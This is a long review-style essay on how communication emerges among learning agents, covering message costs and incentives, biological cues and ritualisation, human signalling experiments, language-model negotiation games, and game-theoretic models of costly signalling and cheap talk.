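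Some methods train agents to send messages that help predict something. In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026) train messages to help predict what agents will observe next. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains them to predict the sender's own action. The second aim calls for caution, since Lowe and colleagues' agents sent messages that predicted their actions even when nobody received them.

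#### Contrastive alignment

*Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (Lo, Foerster and Sengupta, 2023) treats the messages in an episode as partial views of the same situation. Training makes messages from the same episode more alike and messages from different episodes less alike. Each agent can do this with the messages it has received, without access to its partners' networks. In tasks that required communication, agents trained this way learned faster and scored higher than those trained with earlier methods.

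Abouelyazid and Hammad (2026), in *SCALE-COMM*, use a simple form of the contrastive loss:

loss = −ln[exp(similarity to the match ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(similarity to each candidate ÷ τ)]

Suppose there are four candidates, only one is a true match, and τ is 0.5. If every message is identical, the loss is ln 4, or 1.39. If the match has a similarity of 1 and the others 0, the loss is only 0.34, so agents can't do well by all sending the same message.

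That protection matters because agreement alone is easy to achieve. In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026), agents that accepted every message their partner proposed could become closely aligned, but their messages lost most of their variety and were of little use for finding the right picture.

Contrastive methods don't seem to need DIAL's access to other agents. In *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (2025), agents that aligned only their messages developed more meaningful messages than agents that could read each other's internal states. But these methods suit teams in which every agent sends messages and sees part of the same scene. In the warehouse, the listener sends nothing, so the first robot could compare only its own flashes.

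#### When the listener never tries the right action

Improving the speaker won't help if the listener doesn't explore. *Latent Telepathy* (2026) describes robots that learned to communicate on a grid but failed when they had to control their speed and direction continuously. The researchers replaced the learned message with a perfect one-bit signal that identified the blocked corridor. Route quality was 0.44 and 0.53 in two runs, compared with 0.51 without any message. The listener's random variations in steering never amounted to choosing the other corridor, so it couldn't discover how to use the signal.

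### How large must an incentive be to offset a cost?

Most of these methods come from experiments with free messages.

| Incentive | Message cost in the experiments |
|---|---|
| Signalling and listening losses | None in Eccles and colleagues or Villanger and Bojesen |
| Influence reward | None in Jaques and colleagues |
| Errors passed back to the speaker | None in Foerster and colleagues; a price per bit in Kapoor and colleagues, whose agents coped with low prices but not the highest |
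| Contrastive alignment | None in Abouelyazid and Hammad, whose robots don't exchange messages at all once in operation |
| Messages trained to predict the team's reward | A fee of 0.1 per message in Farooq and Iqbal, whose agents still communicated |

The most direct remedy is to reward the speaker for each message. In the two-state model, the reward must be at least the message's cost minus its current value, bDE, to keep the speaker from cutting back. The table assumes the listener watches 75 per cent of the time.

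| D and E | Value of a message | Payment needed at a cost of 0.10 | Payment needed at a cost of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.003 | 0.097 | 0.197 |
| 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 0.40 | 0.12 | none | 0.08 |
| 0.60 | 0.27 | none | none |

At the start, the speaker's reward for communicating has to offset almost the whole cost, and the listener needs a similar reward. This amounts to removing the cost at first, as staged penalties do. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* uses a penalty for never speaking, which likewise gives agents a reason to send something but not to make it informative.

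Incentives like those of Eccles and colleagues instead help the robots learn the code faster. Suppose the speaker earns a bonus of w × |D| whenever it sends, and the listener earns w × |E| whenever it watches. Suppose also that these bonuses count when the speaker chooses a colour and the listener chooses which way to drive, but not when the robots decide whether to use the lamp. D then grows at the rate 2abE + 2aw, and E at the rate 2abD + 2bw.

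In the earlier calculation, two robots that started from a = b = 0.75 and D = E = 1/15, with a cost of 0.20 each, fell silent. With a bonus of w = 0.05 they develop a code, but with w = 0.03 they don't. A bonus of a quarter of the cost is therefore enough, because the robots only need to learn somewhat faster.

When each signal has a cost of 0.50, w = 0.5 is too small, but w = 1, which makes the bonus as valuable as a correct drive, is enough. The robots have only about a dozen updates before they use the lamp in less than half of all rounds, and below that rate even a perfect code isn't worth its cost.

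#### Strong incentives can lock in a mismatch

A bonus of that size creates a new problem by rewarding each robot for strengthening its existing leaning, even if its partner leans the other way. Normally, the weaker of two opposing leanings reverses. With w = 1, the bonus outweighs the reward for correct drives, so each robot perfects its own code, like the two leaders described earlier. The robots then stop sending messages because messages do harm and also carry a penalty.

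Giving the bonus to the speaker alone avoids this, because the listener always moves towards the speaker's code. For the pair with a cost of 0.20 and matching leanings, a speaker's bonus of w = 0.10 is enough. But any speaker-side incentive is limited by the time the listener needs to learn the code. Even if the speaker used a perfect code from the first update, the highest cost the pair could bear would be just above 0.50 each, up from 0.154. Autoencoding or a signalling loss could not exceed that limit from this starting point unless it also made the robots use the lamp more.

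#### Free practice alongside costly messages

*Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a way to train agents with both a task reward and a message penalty. Performance could collapse when the two were used together, so the researchers applied the penalty in only half the episodes and told the agents which episodes had it. The agents could then keep learning what messages meant in the episodes without the penalty.

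In the two-state model, including free rounds gets the robots to communicate in costly rounds when the cost is 0.20. The code improves fast enough in the free rounds that using the lamp becomes worthwhile before the robots stop using it in the costly ones. At a cost of 0.50, they also learn a perfect code, but by then they have stopped using the lamp in costly rounds. A real network might do better because it uses the same weights for both kinds of round, so habits from the free rounds may carry over to the costly ones.

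*Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (2026) continuously adjusts the weight of its efficiency penalty based on how well the agents are currently doing the task.

The maze in *Over-communicate no more* would be a good test of the signalling and listening losses when messages carry a fee, because none of its agent pairs had an added incentive to communicate. Since silence counted as a symbol, the signalling loss would have penalised a speaker for always staying silent. The listening loss alone could not have penalised this, because a listener that always receives the same symbol has no differences to respond to.

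## Can communication start from behaviour that already has a meaning?

An engineer can add the incentives in the previous section only by changing the agents' rewards. Two agents can also start communicating without such changes if either already behaves in a way the other can use. A listener may respond to red lamps because it has worked with another speaker, or a speaker's movements may show where the delivery is before the speaker has any code.

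### A partner with a fixed code

As shown earlier, a speaker can learn a code its listener already has, even if it loses something with each message, and it learns quickly. Suppose the second robot always watches the lamp and follows a fixed code, so b = E = 1. The first robot has no code (D = 0), sends in 75 per cent of rounds and loses 0.20 per flash. D then grows at 1.5 per unit of time, and a flash gains more than it loses once D passes 0.20, after about 0.13 units of time, or three updates of the size used before. By then the speaker has cut its sending only from 75 to 73 per cent, and it has a perfect code after 13 updates. The listener, which also loses 0.20 per delivery, gains more than it loses from the fourth update. With the same losses, two untrained robots ended up silent.

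With E fixed at 1, every improvement in D brings an immediate benefit. The arms that Chauhan and Bera trained with a ready-made listener had the same advantage.

An agent between two partners with fixed codes has an equally simple task. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* describes a chain in which a speaker flashes red or blue to a translator, who then shows green or yellow to a listener. When all three start from nothing, the code evolves very slowly. If the speaker and listener already have codes, even different ones, the correct translation always succeeds, showing the same colour every time succeeds half the time, and the reversed translation never succeeds. The correct translation is always the best rule, so it evolves much faster.

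#### Does a slow partner work as well?

Lőrincz and colleagues attribute the problem to agents learning at about the same rate, which suggests that slowing one down should help. In the two-state model, this helps only if the slow agent already knows something. The table shows what happens when the listener changes both its watching and its responses more slowly than the speaker changes its behaviour.

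| Starting point | Cost to each | Listener's speed compared with the speaker's | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both nearly untrained (D = E = 1/15) | 0.14 | the same | a code |
| Both nearly untrained (D = E = 1/15) | 0.14 | a quarter | silence |
| Listener has a code, speaker leans the other way (E = 1, D = −0.7) | 0.20 | the same | silence |
| Listener has a code, speaker leans the other way (E = 1, D = −0.7) | 0.20 | a tenth | the listener's code |
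| Listener has a code, speaker leans the other way (E = 1, D = −0.7) | 0.20 | zero | the listener's code |

When a beginner learns slowly, the code takes longer to develop, but its partner still gives up at the usual speed. Slow learning helps when the listener is an expert that already has a code, because its code stays steady long enough for the speaker to abandon a bad habit. If the expert learns as fast as the speaker, its responses become less consistent and it watches less, so the speaker no longer has a reason to keep sending.

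Evolving populations seem to benefit more often from unequal speeds. In *Responsiveness and Robustness in the David Lewis Signaling Game*, Brusse and Bruner found that signalling often became more likely when selection acted more strongly on one role than on the other. This may be because a population can start with a strong leaning by chance, which the slower role then preserves.

### Cues and existing reactions

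Biologists have found that in nature, behaviour that evolved for some other purpose can take the place of a fixed partner supplied by an engineer. They distinguish signals from cues and coercion. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* defines a signal as an act that evolved because of its effect on others, and that has this effect because their response evolved too. With a cue, only the response evolved for the interaction. For example, an animal has to bare its teeth before it bites, so an opponent that has evolved to back away at the sight avoids the bite. With coercion, only the act evolved for the interaction, as when one animal pushes another.

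*The evolution of communication* argues that a signal and its response are unlikely to appear at the same moment, and predicts that communication will emerge only where cues or coercion came first. There are two main routes:

- In ritualisation, others already read a cue, and the animal producing it evolves to make use of their response. Animals that left their territory to urinate marked its edge without meaning to, and urine later became a territorial signal.
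- In sensory manipulation, a reaction already exists and a sender evolves to trigger it. Female water mites respond to vibrations because vibrations help them find prey. Males court them by shaking their legs in the water.

Both routes also remove much of the early cost. An animal that has to urinate will do so whether or not a neighbour notices, and a hungry water mite stays alert to vibrations even if no male is courting her. Both behaviours continue without a response from another animal, whereas the robots stopped using the lamp because no other robot had yet responded to it.

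A cue needn't be very reliable for a listener to learn it. Suppose the first robot's ordinary movements give D = 0.25, so a listener that read them perfectly would pick the right door 62.5 per cent of the time. A second robot that starts at b = 0.75 and E = 0, and loses 0.20 each time it looks, will still learn to read them, because perfect reading gains it 0.25. For about the first 55 updates, looking loses it more than it gains, and the rate at which it watches falls to about 49 per cent before recovering. If D were below 0.20, the second robot would stop looking however long the cue lasted.

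*How do communication systems emerge?* (2012), by Scott-Phillips, Blythe, Gardner and West, models both routes mathematically. In this model, a state with no interaction is evolutionarily stable even when communication would benefit both sides, which matches the silent equilibrium of the two robots. The conditions for sensory manipulation are stricter than those for ritualisation, which may be why biologists report ritualisation more often. An action that becomes a signal through ritualisation must already have benefited the animal performing it, but a reaction that a sender exploits through sensory manipulation needn't have benefited the reacting animal in that situation.

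#### Lights and food

Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014), in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, tested these ideas with simulated agents on a grid. Each agent had a light and could move in search of food. Four inherited numbers set how often it used the light, whether the light depended on food, how often it moved and whether it headed for lights. Agents that ate more had more offspring. Blythe and Scott-Phillips ran each condition 500 times, with each run lasting 1,000 generations.

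When all four numbers started at zero, communication never emerged. Each mutation changed only one number, and no single change could make agents both light up on food and head for lights. Communication did emerge when agents started with one of these behaviours, and it emerged more readily when that behaviour was lighting up on food.

Blythe and Scott-Phillips suspected that this difference between the two halves arose because moving around can lead an agent to food even without lights, while lighting up has no benefit until others respond. To test this, they gave agents that used their lights a head start equal to what they would have gained by moving, and the difference disappeared. It therefore matters whether the missing half is useful on its own while it develops. However, the runs that started from zero do not fit this explanation well. The most common agents in those runs hardly moved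 even at the end, although moving should have helped them too.

Agents could see only the lights of others with identical inherited numbers. This removed any incentive to mislead but left a new mutant with nobody to signal to until it had offspring. The simulation also allowed only one workable code, so it tests how agents come to use a channel but not how they choose between "red means north" and "red means south".

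Agents that can use an existing cue may not develop a dedicated signal. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* (2023), when simulated foragers returned to the nest and how long they stayed there indicated where food was, and selection turned this timing into a signal. The agents could also vary the strength of a dedicated signal, but communicating this way required speakers and listeners to evolve together and took longer to develop. Signal strength never became a means of communication in runs where the agents were free to use timing.

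### Robots with no lamp

The agents with lights still had a device that was useful for little except signalling. In *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels*, Quinn (2001) used simulated robots with no such device. Each had two wheels and eight sensors that detected objects less than 5 centimetres away. A pair had ten seconds to move at least 25 centimetres together without colliding or losing contact. Neither robot had an assigned role, and because they were round, neither could sense which way the other was facing.

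In 27 of 30 runs, the robots evolved to do this almost perfectly, with one leading and the other following. In the run Quinn analysed, both robots began by turning on the spot. The first to face its partner moved up close and rocked back and forth. The partner kept turning, then reversed away once it had turned far enough, and the first robot followed. A robot that sensed a very close partner while still turning became the leader, and one that didn't became the follower. Quinn traced this through the robots' neural network and confirmed that a saturated side sensor caused the reversal.

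The history of that run shows where the signal came from:

| Generation | What the robots did |
|---|---|
| 20–50 | Drove straight ahead and lost each other |
| 50–100 | Learned to stop or turn before a collision, so pairs that met head-on got stuck, edging towards each other and away again |
| About 110 | Some robots reversed when a partner stayed close, and the partner, finding its way clear, drove on after them |
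| 110–370 | Robots that reversed and robots that didn't became better at leading and following |

The full signal took roughly another thousand generations to evolve. Reversing was useful from the start because the other robot already drove forward, and pairs ended up close together because both robots already avoided collisions. No stage required a behaviour that would become useful only after the other robot evolved a response.

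Arranz, Noble and Silverman, in *The origins of communication revisited* (2011), reproduced this behaviour with different sensors and a different control system, so it doesn't depend on the details of Quinn's robots. But they doubted that it was communication. In their example, circling the block until a friend sees your car and comes out is coordination, while sounding the horn three times is communication. They looked for signs that the rocking had become exaggerated over time because it informed the partner. In some runs where the robots had a memory, two steps forward and back replaced one, but there was no general trend, and they judged the behaviour a borderline case of communication at best.

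The rocking passes the tests for signalling and listening described earlier, because it depends on which robot faced its partner first and the partner acts on it. But a robot that has to approach its partner anyway gives up nothing extra by signalling, and Arranz and colleagues point out that the pair has very little to communicate. Quinn's result shows how a response can arise before there is any signal, but it is less helpful in explaining how a code for many states could emerge.

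### How people invent signals

People can set up signals on purpose, which makes them a useful comparison. Galantucci (2005), in *An Experimental Study of the Emergence of Human Communication Systems*, had pairs of strangers play a video game from separate places. Each player controlled a figure in one of four rooms, and the two figures had to end up in the same room after each changed rooms at most once. Without communication, the best success rate they could achieve was 50 per cent. They could communicate by drawing on a pad, but the lines drifted downwards and faded, so letters and most pictures were impossible.

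Nine of the ten pairs solved the game within three hours, in 76 minutes on average, although one of the nine needed repeated hints from the experimenter. In some pairs, a player who saw a sign and then happened to find the partner in a certain room would try the same sign later. The four such pairs that succeeded without hints took 99 minutes on average. Four other pairs, who went round the rooms together and agreed on a sign for each, took 32 minutes on average. When both players are in the same room, the listener already knows what the sign probably stands for and only has to learn the sign itself.

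In the pair that failed, one player used the same sign for "where I am" and "where I am going". The partner tried several times to fix the meaning, but the player ignored these attempts.

#### A signal that looks like a signal

Galantucci's players knew that marks on the pad were messages. Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie (2009), in *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication*, designed a game in which players lacked that knowledge. Each player moved a stick figure around a box of four coloured squares and scored by finishing on the same colour as their partner. Players could see both figures move but could see only the colours in their own box. They could communicate only through the movements they also used to reach a square, so the partner had to notice that a movement was a message. Scott-Phillips (2012), in *The origins of human communication*, gives an everyday example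 in which he catches a waitress's eye and tilts his mug in a stylised way, and she understands that he wants more coffee.

Seven of twelve pairs succeeded. Five of them did so in much the same way:

1. Both players fell into the habit of going to one colour, usually red, whenever they had it.
2. A player with no red square did something odd, such as moving back and forth along one side of the box.
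3. The partner took this to mean "no red" and chose another colour.
4. After the pair had settled on the same second colour often enough, the movement came to mean that colour.
5. The players then quickly found movements for the other two.

In the other two successful pairs, one player invented a whole code and kept using it until the partner worked it out, much like the fixed partner in the two-state model.

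The experimenters then changed the rules so that a colour that had just scored was never available to both players in the next round. Pairs could no longer succeed by sticking to a favourite colour, though every code that had worked before would still have worked. Only two of twelve new pairs succeeded. Across both versions, 17 pairs made a movement that looked like an attempt to signal. The partner recognised it in all six pairs that had a favourite colour, but in only three of the eleven that didn't. Abler pairs may have been more likely both to settle on a favourite colour and to recognise a signal, so the rule change is better evidence that a favourite colour helps communication start.

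Blythe and Scott-Phillips regard these players as an exception to their simulations, because people built a code without any existing signals or responses. They attribute this to a third route, also included in the 2012 model, in which people communicate that they intend to communicate. I think the players are less of an exception than they seem, because most successful pairs first created a shared habit that scored points without communication, then signalled by breaking it. When the habit stopped scoring points, most pairs failed, even though the players were adults who already had a language.

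#### Learning without being told who was right

In these games the players saw whether they had scored. Blythe and Fisch (2025), in *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication*, ask how a code could start without that feedback. In their model, the speaker picks a topic and, with some randomness, sends the signal it has most often associated with that topic. The listener guesses the topic from the context and its own memories, then stores the guess as though it were correct.

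In a large population, a code emerges from nothing if

λα < C(1 − V)(A − (1 − V)/(1 + V)).

Here λ is the rate of forgetting and α is the variety of signals that agents expect. C measures how much the context narrows down the topic, A how closely the speaker's and listener's expectations about the topic match, and V how much individuals differ in their use of signals. All except α have a maximum of 1.

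If V is zero, the right-hand side can't be positive, so agents that all behave identically never start communicating. But small differences between them are enough. With λ = 0.01, α = 0.05 and C = 0.05, V has to be only about 0.005 if agents' attention is perfectly aligned, and about 0.06 if A is 0.9. Learning pulls each agent towards the average use in the population. When one signal is slightly ahead for a topic, the pull is strongest on agents who rarely use it, so its use increases overall.

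This code needs a different kind of existing behaviour, in which agents attend to the same things and imitate one another. Galantucci's players who toured the rooms together had set up these conditions. The code also avoids the start-up trap, but in a way that wouldn't help the robots. Its agents face no penalty for signalling and never decide whether to signal, so useless early messages can't discourage them.

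### Agents that already have a language

Language models can talk to each other without having to invent words. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of them share a limited stock of resources. Each model had private projects that needed different mixtures, such as three units of wood and two of stone. Each could send up to five free messages before both placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the stock, neither scored. A game lasted four rounds.

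Efficiency here is the pair's joint reward as a share of the highest joint reward possible. Yao and colleagues varied how much the two models' goals conflicted and compared the results with games in which the models couldn't talk.

| Conflict between goals | Efficiency without talk | Efficiency with talk | Rounds within supply without talk | Rounds within supply with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
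| Moderate | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| None | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

Talk helped even when the goals were fully compatible, because several plans could be equally good and the models still had to choose the same one. Every model could find the best joint plan on its own when given all the information, but when their goals conflicted strongly, pairs that talked found it in only 33 per cent of rounds.

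Yao and colleagues attribute this to failures of grounding, the process by which partners establish that they have understood each other well enough to act. Some pairs repeated an early plan that was merely acceptable, or split resources equally when their projects called for an unequal split. Others reached an agreement and then broke it. One model would propose a division and its partner would accept, but the first would then work out its order from scratch, ignoring the agreement. According to a model's grading of the transcripts, pairs abandoned an agreement in 41.7 per cent of the rounds in which they ordered too much.

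Lack of information explains only part of the gap. When Yao and colleagues showed one pairing of models each other's projects in advance, efficiency rose from 79.6 to 85.3 per cent and needless equal splits fell from 5.0 to 1.7 per cent of rounds. But the share of rounds with the best possible result didn't improve, broken agreements were almost as common as before, and the models stuck to poor early plans about twice as often. Some broken agreements may have been deliberate, since the models' interests partly conflicted. The researchers say they can't yet distinguish these from failures to keep track. They didn't test the most capable models.

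The rise from 18.0 to 63.2 per cent shows how much a shared code can help two agents once they have one, but not how agents without one could develop it. Like the simulated software teams described earlier, the models understood each other from the first message, so they never went through a period of useless messages. Their failures came later, in turning words they both understood into a plan they both carried out. Studying the start-up problem in this game would require replacing the models' words with symbols that have no agreed meaning and deducting points for each symbol sent.

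## When interests conflict, can a cost make signals more informative?

So far, a cost has only been an obstacle, because neither robot had a reason to mislead the other. If a speaker can gain by lying, the listener has good reason to ignore it, and a cost may then help by removing that gain. A flat cost, the same for every speaker and message, usually can't do this, because the signal has to cost more for a speaker who is lying than for one telling the truth.

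### A signal that only some speakers want to buy

*The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* (Wagner, 2013) studies the standard example, Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market. A worker knows whether she is able, but the employer doesn't. Before applying, she can buy an education, which in this model needn't teach her anything useful. She is the speaker, her ability is the state, the education is the signal, and the wage is the listener's action. Their interests conflict because every worker wants the high wage, while the employer wants to pay it only to able workers.

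In Sahitaj and colleagues' version, the high wage is 2 and the low wage is 0. An education costs an able worker 1 and a less able worker 3. Suppose the employer pays the high wage to educated workers and the low wage to everyone else. The table shows what each worker gains by buying an education, first with these costs and then with four alternatives.

| Cost to an able worker | Cost to a less able worker | Able worker's gain | Less able worker's gain | Who buys it |
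|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | only able workers |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | everyone |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | nobody |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | everyone |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | −1 | only able workers |

With the original costs, education identifies able workers perfectly. The flat fees in the second and third rows change both workers' gains by the same amount, so either everyone buys an education or nobody does, and the employer learns nothing. Unequal costs work only if the wage gap of 2 lies between them, and in the fourth row both costs are below it.

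A cost that is the same for every speaker can still separate speakers who value the response differently. A starving chick gains more from a meal than a well-fed one, so the same tiring call may be worth making only for the starving chick.

In the last row, honest speakers bear no cost, and the signal works because a less able worker would lose by copying it. This matters for the handicap principle, the biologist Amotz Zahavi's proposal that extravagant traits such as the peacock's train are honest because they are costly. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* disputes the principle and notes that the train doesn't hinder the peacock's movement. Males with longer trains take off faster.

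Speakers may also prefer to do without honest signals. In Sahitaj and colleagues' version, 60 per cent of workers are able, so an employer with no information does best by paying everyone 2. Honest signalling benefits the employer but lowers an able worker's net income from 2 to 1 and a less able worker's from 2 to 0.

### What a free message can still convey

If messages are free, a false one costs the speaker no more to send than a true one. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information such messages can still convey. In the version that Calvano and colleagues describe, the state x is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants its action to equal x, the speaker wants it to equal x + b, and each loses the square of the distance between the action and its own target. The bias b measures how far their interests diverge.

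Suppose b is 0.1 and the listener takes every report literally. A speaker that sees 0.5 can get its preferred action by reporting 0.6. A sensible listener would then subtract 0.1 from every report, and the speaker would respond by exaggerating more, so exact reports can't last.

A coarser code can. Suppose the speaker says "low" when x is below some boundary t and "high" when it is above. The listener's best actions are the midpoints of the two ranges, t/2 and (1 + t)/2. A speaker exactly at the boundary must have no preference between the two words, so its ideal action, t + b, has to lie halfway between the listener's two actions:

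t + b = (2t + 1)/4, which gives t = ½ − 2b.

If the bias is below 1/12, a code with three words is possible as well as one with two. With a bias of 0.1, the boundary in the two-word code is 0.3, and the listener chooses 0.15 or 0.65. A speaker at 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. With a bias of 0.2, the speaker says "low" for only the bottom tenth of states. At 0.25 the boundary reaches zero, and only babbling is possible. Messages therefore carry less information as interests diverge, and they carry none even before interests are completely opposed.

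Learning agents behave roughly as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) simulated two independent reinforcement learners playing Crawford and Sobel's game. The pairs settled into equilibrium, and the speaker's messages became less informative as the bias rose. At intermediate biases, the messages were as informative as in the best or second-best equilibrium.

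Calvano and colleagues studied a learning speaker paired with a listener that always responds in the best way to the speaker's current rule. They proved that this game has no stable outcome if there is any conflict of interest, and in simulations the speaker never settled on a rule. It used a single message for all states above some threshold. Below the threshold, it gave almost every state its own message, but in each state it had an incentive to use the message for the state above, so the meanings kept shifting. Both agents still earned more than in the best of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria.

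This result depends on a listener that keeps up with every change in what the signals mean. A listener that had to learn the new meanings from experience would lag behind, which may be why Condorelli and Furlan's pairs ended up in ordinary equilibria instead.

Experimenting can create a small conflict even when interests coincide. If a speaker sends a random message 10 per cent of the time, a listener that receives the message for state 1 should choose 0.95 rather than 1, because some of those messages were sent at random. The speaker then has a reason to exaggerate. The loss is small in Calvano and colleagues' main setting with common interests, where every stable outcome achieves at least 98 per cent of the possible gain.

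### Negotiating with symbols

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, had pairs of neural networks divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had its own hidden values for the three items. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, neither scored. The researchers varied the number of turns at random because, with a fixed limit, the first agent learned to wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that its partner had to accept.

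The agents could have two channels. One was for cheap talk and carried strings of symbols with no prior meaning. The other showed each agent its partner's proposals. Without it, an agent could accept a proposal but couldn't see what was in it.

The table gives the average joint reward as a share of the maximum, over 20 random seeds. Self-interested agents received the value of their own items, and prosocial agents received the sum of both agents' values.

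| Agents | No channel | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Self-interested agents gained nothing from the symbols. Their messages mostly repeated a single symbol, and one agent or the other, at random, took all the items. Prosocial agents learned to use the symbols, so the networks were capable of it. But communication could improve their results only a little, because a prosocial pair can do well without it if one agent takes everything it values.

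When self-interested agents could see each other's proposals, they divided the items fairly and made concessions during the negotiation. But proposals, unlike symbols, are binding once accepted and have a meaning fixed by the rules of the game. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the agents' trouble with symbols came from the temptation to lie and how much from having to invent a code.

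Crawford and Sobel's theory allows some communication when interests diverge. In the example above, a two-word code survives any bias below 0.25. Cao and colleagues see their result as consistent with the theory, but they overstate it when they say it predicts no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. They also suggest that the agents' lack of memory contributed to their result. An agent that can't remember earlier games can't punish a partner for lying in them.

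*Emergent Communication under Competition* tested cases between fully shared and fully opposed interests. The speaker and the listener have targets on a circle, a fixed angle apart, and each does better the closer the listener's action lands to its own target. At 0 degrees their interests coincide, and at 180 degrees one agent's gain is the other's loss. Agents trained with standard methods communicated less as the angle grew, and hardly at all at 120 degrees or more.

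A random guess misses by 90 degrees on average. If the listener learned its own target exactly and went there, it would miss the speaker's target by the angle between the two targets, so the speaker gains from complete openness only when that angle is below 90 degrees. The researchers therefore distinguish communication, which benefits both agents, from manipulation, which benefits one at the other's expense.

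They also returned to the negotiation game, where they couldn't reproduce Cao and colleagues' result with the symbol channel and found that one of the two agents did better by hiding information. After they changed the game slightly so that both could benefit, selfish agents learned to communicate. Conflict alone therefore doesn't rule out a code, provided each agent still gains from using it.

### Full honesty is hard to reach

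Costly signals can support honesty where free ones can't, but learners still have to reach the honest outcome. Wagner tested this with populations of workers and employers. An able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one 1. An education of level e costs a less able worker e and an able worker e/2, so any level between 1 and 2 can separate the two types. Employers either trust education, paying 2 to those who have it and 1 to everyone else, or ignore it and pay everyone the average worth.

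When e is between 1 and 2, honest signalling is a strict equilibrium, and so is pooling, in which nobody gets an education and employers ignore it. A tipping point separates the two. An able worker gains by signalling only if more than e/2 of employers trust education. An employer gains by trusting it only if the share of workers who signal honestly exceeds the share of workers who are able, because otherwise too many able workers have no education and trusting employers underpay them.

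Suppose half of all workers are able and e is 1.2. If we ignore workers who would buy an education whatever their ability, the population returns to pooling when fewer than half of workers signal honestly and fewer than 60 per cent of employers trust the signal. Workers and employers have to pass the tipping point together, as with the silent robots that had a perfect code.

Wagner used two learning processes, the replicator dynamics and the best-response dynamics. In the best-response dynamics, a few agents at a time switch to whichever rule currently has the highest payoff. Honest signalling had a small basin of attraction under both processes.

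Part of the difficulty could come from giving employers only two rules. When almost nobody signals, an employer would do better with a third rule that pays 2 to the few educated workers and about 1.5 to the rest. With the numbers above, though, signalling still wouldn't start, because an able worker would keep 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 with an education and earn about 1.5 without one. If only one worker in five were able, the wage without an education would be about 1.2, and able workers would gain by signalling from the start.

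#### Partly honest signals

Populations reached a partly honest outcome more easily. Suppose e is only 0.6, so a less able worker would gain by buying an education if every employer trusted it. Full honesty is then impossible, but there is an equilibrium with these features:

- every able worker buys an education
- half of the less able workers buy one too
- 60 per cent of employers trust it.

A less able worker earns 1.2 on average with or without an education, so she has no reason to change. An educated worker has a two-thirds chance of being able, compared with one-half among all workers, and a worker without an education is certainly less able. Game theorists call this a hybrid equilibrium.

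Populations that start near the hybrid equilibrium settle into it under the best-response dynamics but circle it indefinitely under the replicator dynamics. When many employers trust education, more of the less able workers get it. Employers then become suspicious, and fewer of these workers find education worthwhile. At every signal cost Wagner tried, more starting points led to the hybrid equilibrium or to cycles around it than to full honesty, even when both outcomes were possible in the same game.

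Biologists have found the same pattern in models of animal signals. In *Between Cheap and Costly Signals* (2013), Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger argued that partly honest communication is at least as plausible as traditional costly signalling, and doesn't need a large cost. In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (2015), Kane and Zollman compared the two in simulations of the Sir Philip Sidney game, a model of chicks begging for food. When both were possible, partly honest signalling was far more likely to evolve.

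*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes a laboratory experiment by Rubin and colleagues in which human players with conflicting interests developed partly informative signals. The experiment compared these players only with players whose interests coincided, so it doesn't show whether the cost of the signals made them informative.

These results fit what happened to the robots. A less costly signal is easier to establish, but once established it conveys less because more speakers can bear the cost of misusing it.

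### What the 2026 convergence theorem covers

An outcome with a small basin of attraction can still be stable once agents reach it. Sahitaj and colleagues prove that, in signalling games with equal numbers of states, signals and actions, an equilibrium that uses every signal is variationally stable if and only if it is strict. Variational stability means that, from any nearby point, the slopes of the agents' payoffs point back towards the equilibrium on balance. In these games, such a strict equilibrium is separating, which means each state has its own signal.

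Their proof also gives a distance within which this must hold. In the job-market game with wages of 2 and 0 and costs of 1 and 3, each type of worker has some probability of choosing the wrong signal, and the employer has some probability of paying the wrong wage after each signal. The proof guarantees the result only if these four probabilities add up to less than 1.25 per cent, though the true basin of attraction is larger.

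The theorem doesn't cover pooling because its proof relies on what the listener should believe after each signal, and the speaker's behaviour doesn't determine this for signals that are never sent. In the experiments, learners still mostly converged to strict pooling equilibria. In two games where pooling at one particular signal was the only equilibrium, all but one of the 800 runs reached it.

That evidence is weaker than it seems, because the speaker in those two games had no reason to use one of the two signals. It earned the speaker 0.5 and the other earned 2, whatever the speaker's type and whatever the listener did. In a third game, the speaker's payoff depended only on the listener's action, and there were several pooling equilibria. From random starting points, between 82 and 98 per cent of runs reached one of them, depending on the algorithm.

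The main separating game was just as easy. The speaker received a reward of 2 for sending the signal that matched its type, so its signals would become perfectly clear even if the listener ignored them, like an animal's cue. All four algorithms reached the honest equilibrium in every run, but they never had to solve the start-up problem.

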